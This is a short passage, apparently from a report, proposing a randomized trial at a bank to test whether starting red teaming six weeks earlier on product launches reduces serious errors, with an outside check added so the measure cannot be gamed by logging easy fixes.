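The review has shown how common the problem is at this bank and given the board some idea of the cause, but it has not shown whether starting red teaming earlier would help. To test that, the bank could choose ten of its next 20 launches at random and start red teaming six weeks sooner on those. It should decide how to measure success before the trial begins. One measure is the share of serious findings fixed before launch, but a team could raise that share by logging faults that are easy to fix. The bank should therefore also have someone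 outside the team check a fixed number of each product's outputs a month after launch and count the serious errors.

With twenty launches, the bank could detect only a large effect. If it sees no improvement, it could extend the trial, or test whether letting the red team delay a launch works better than giving it more time.
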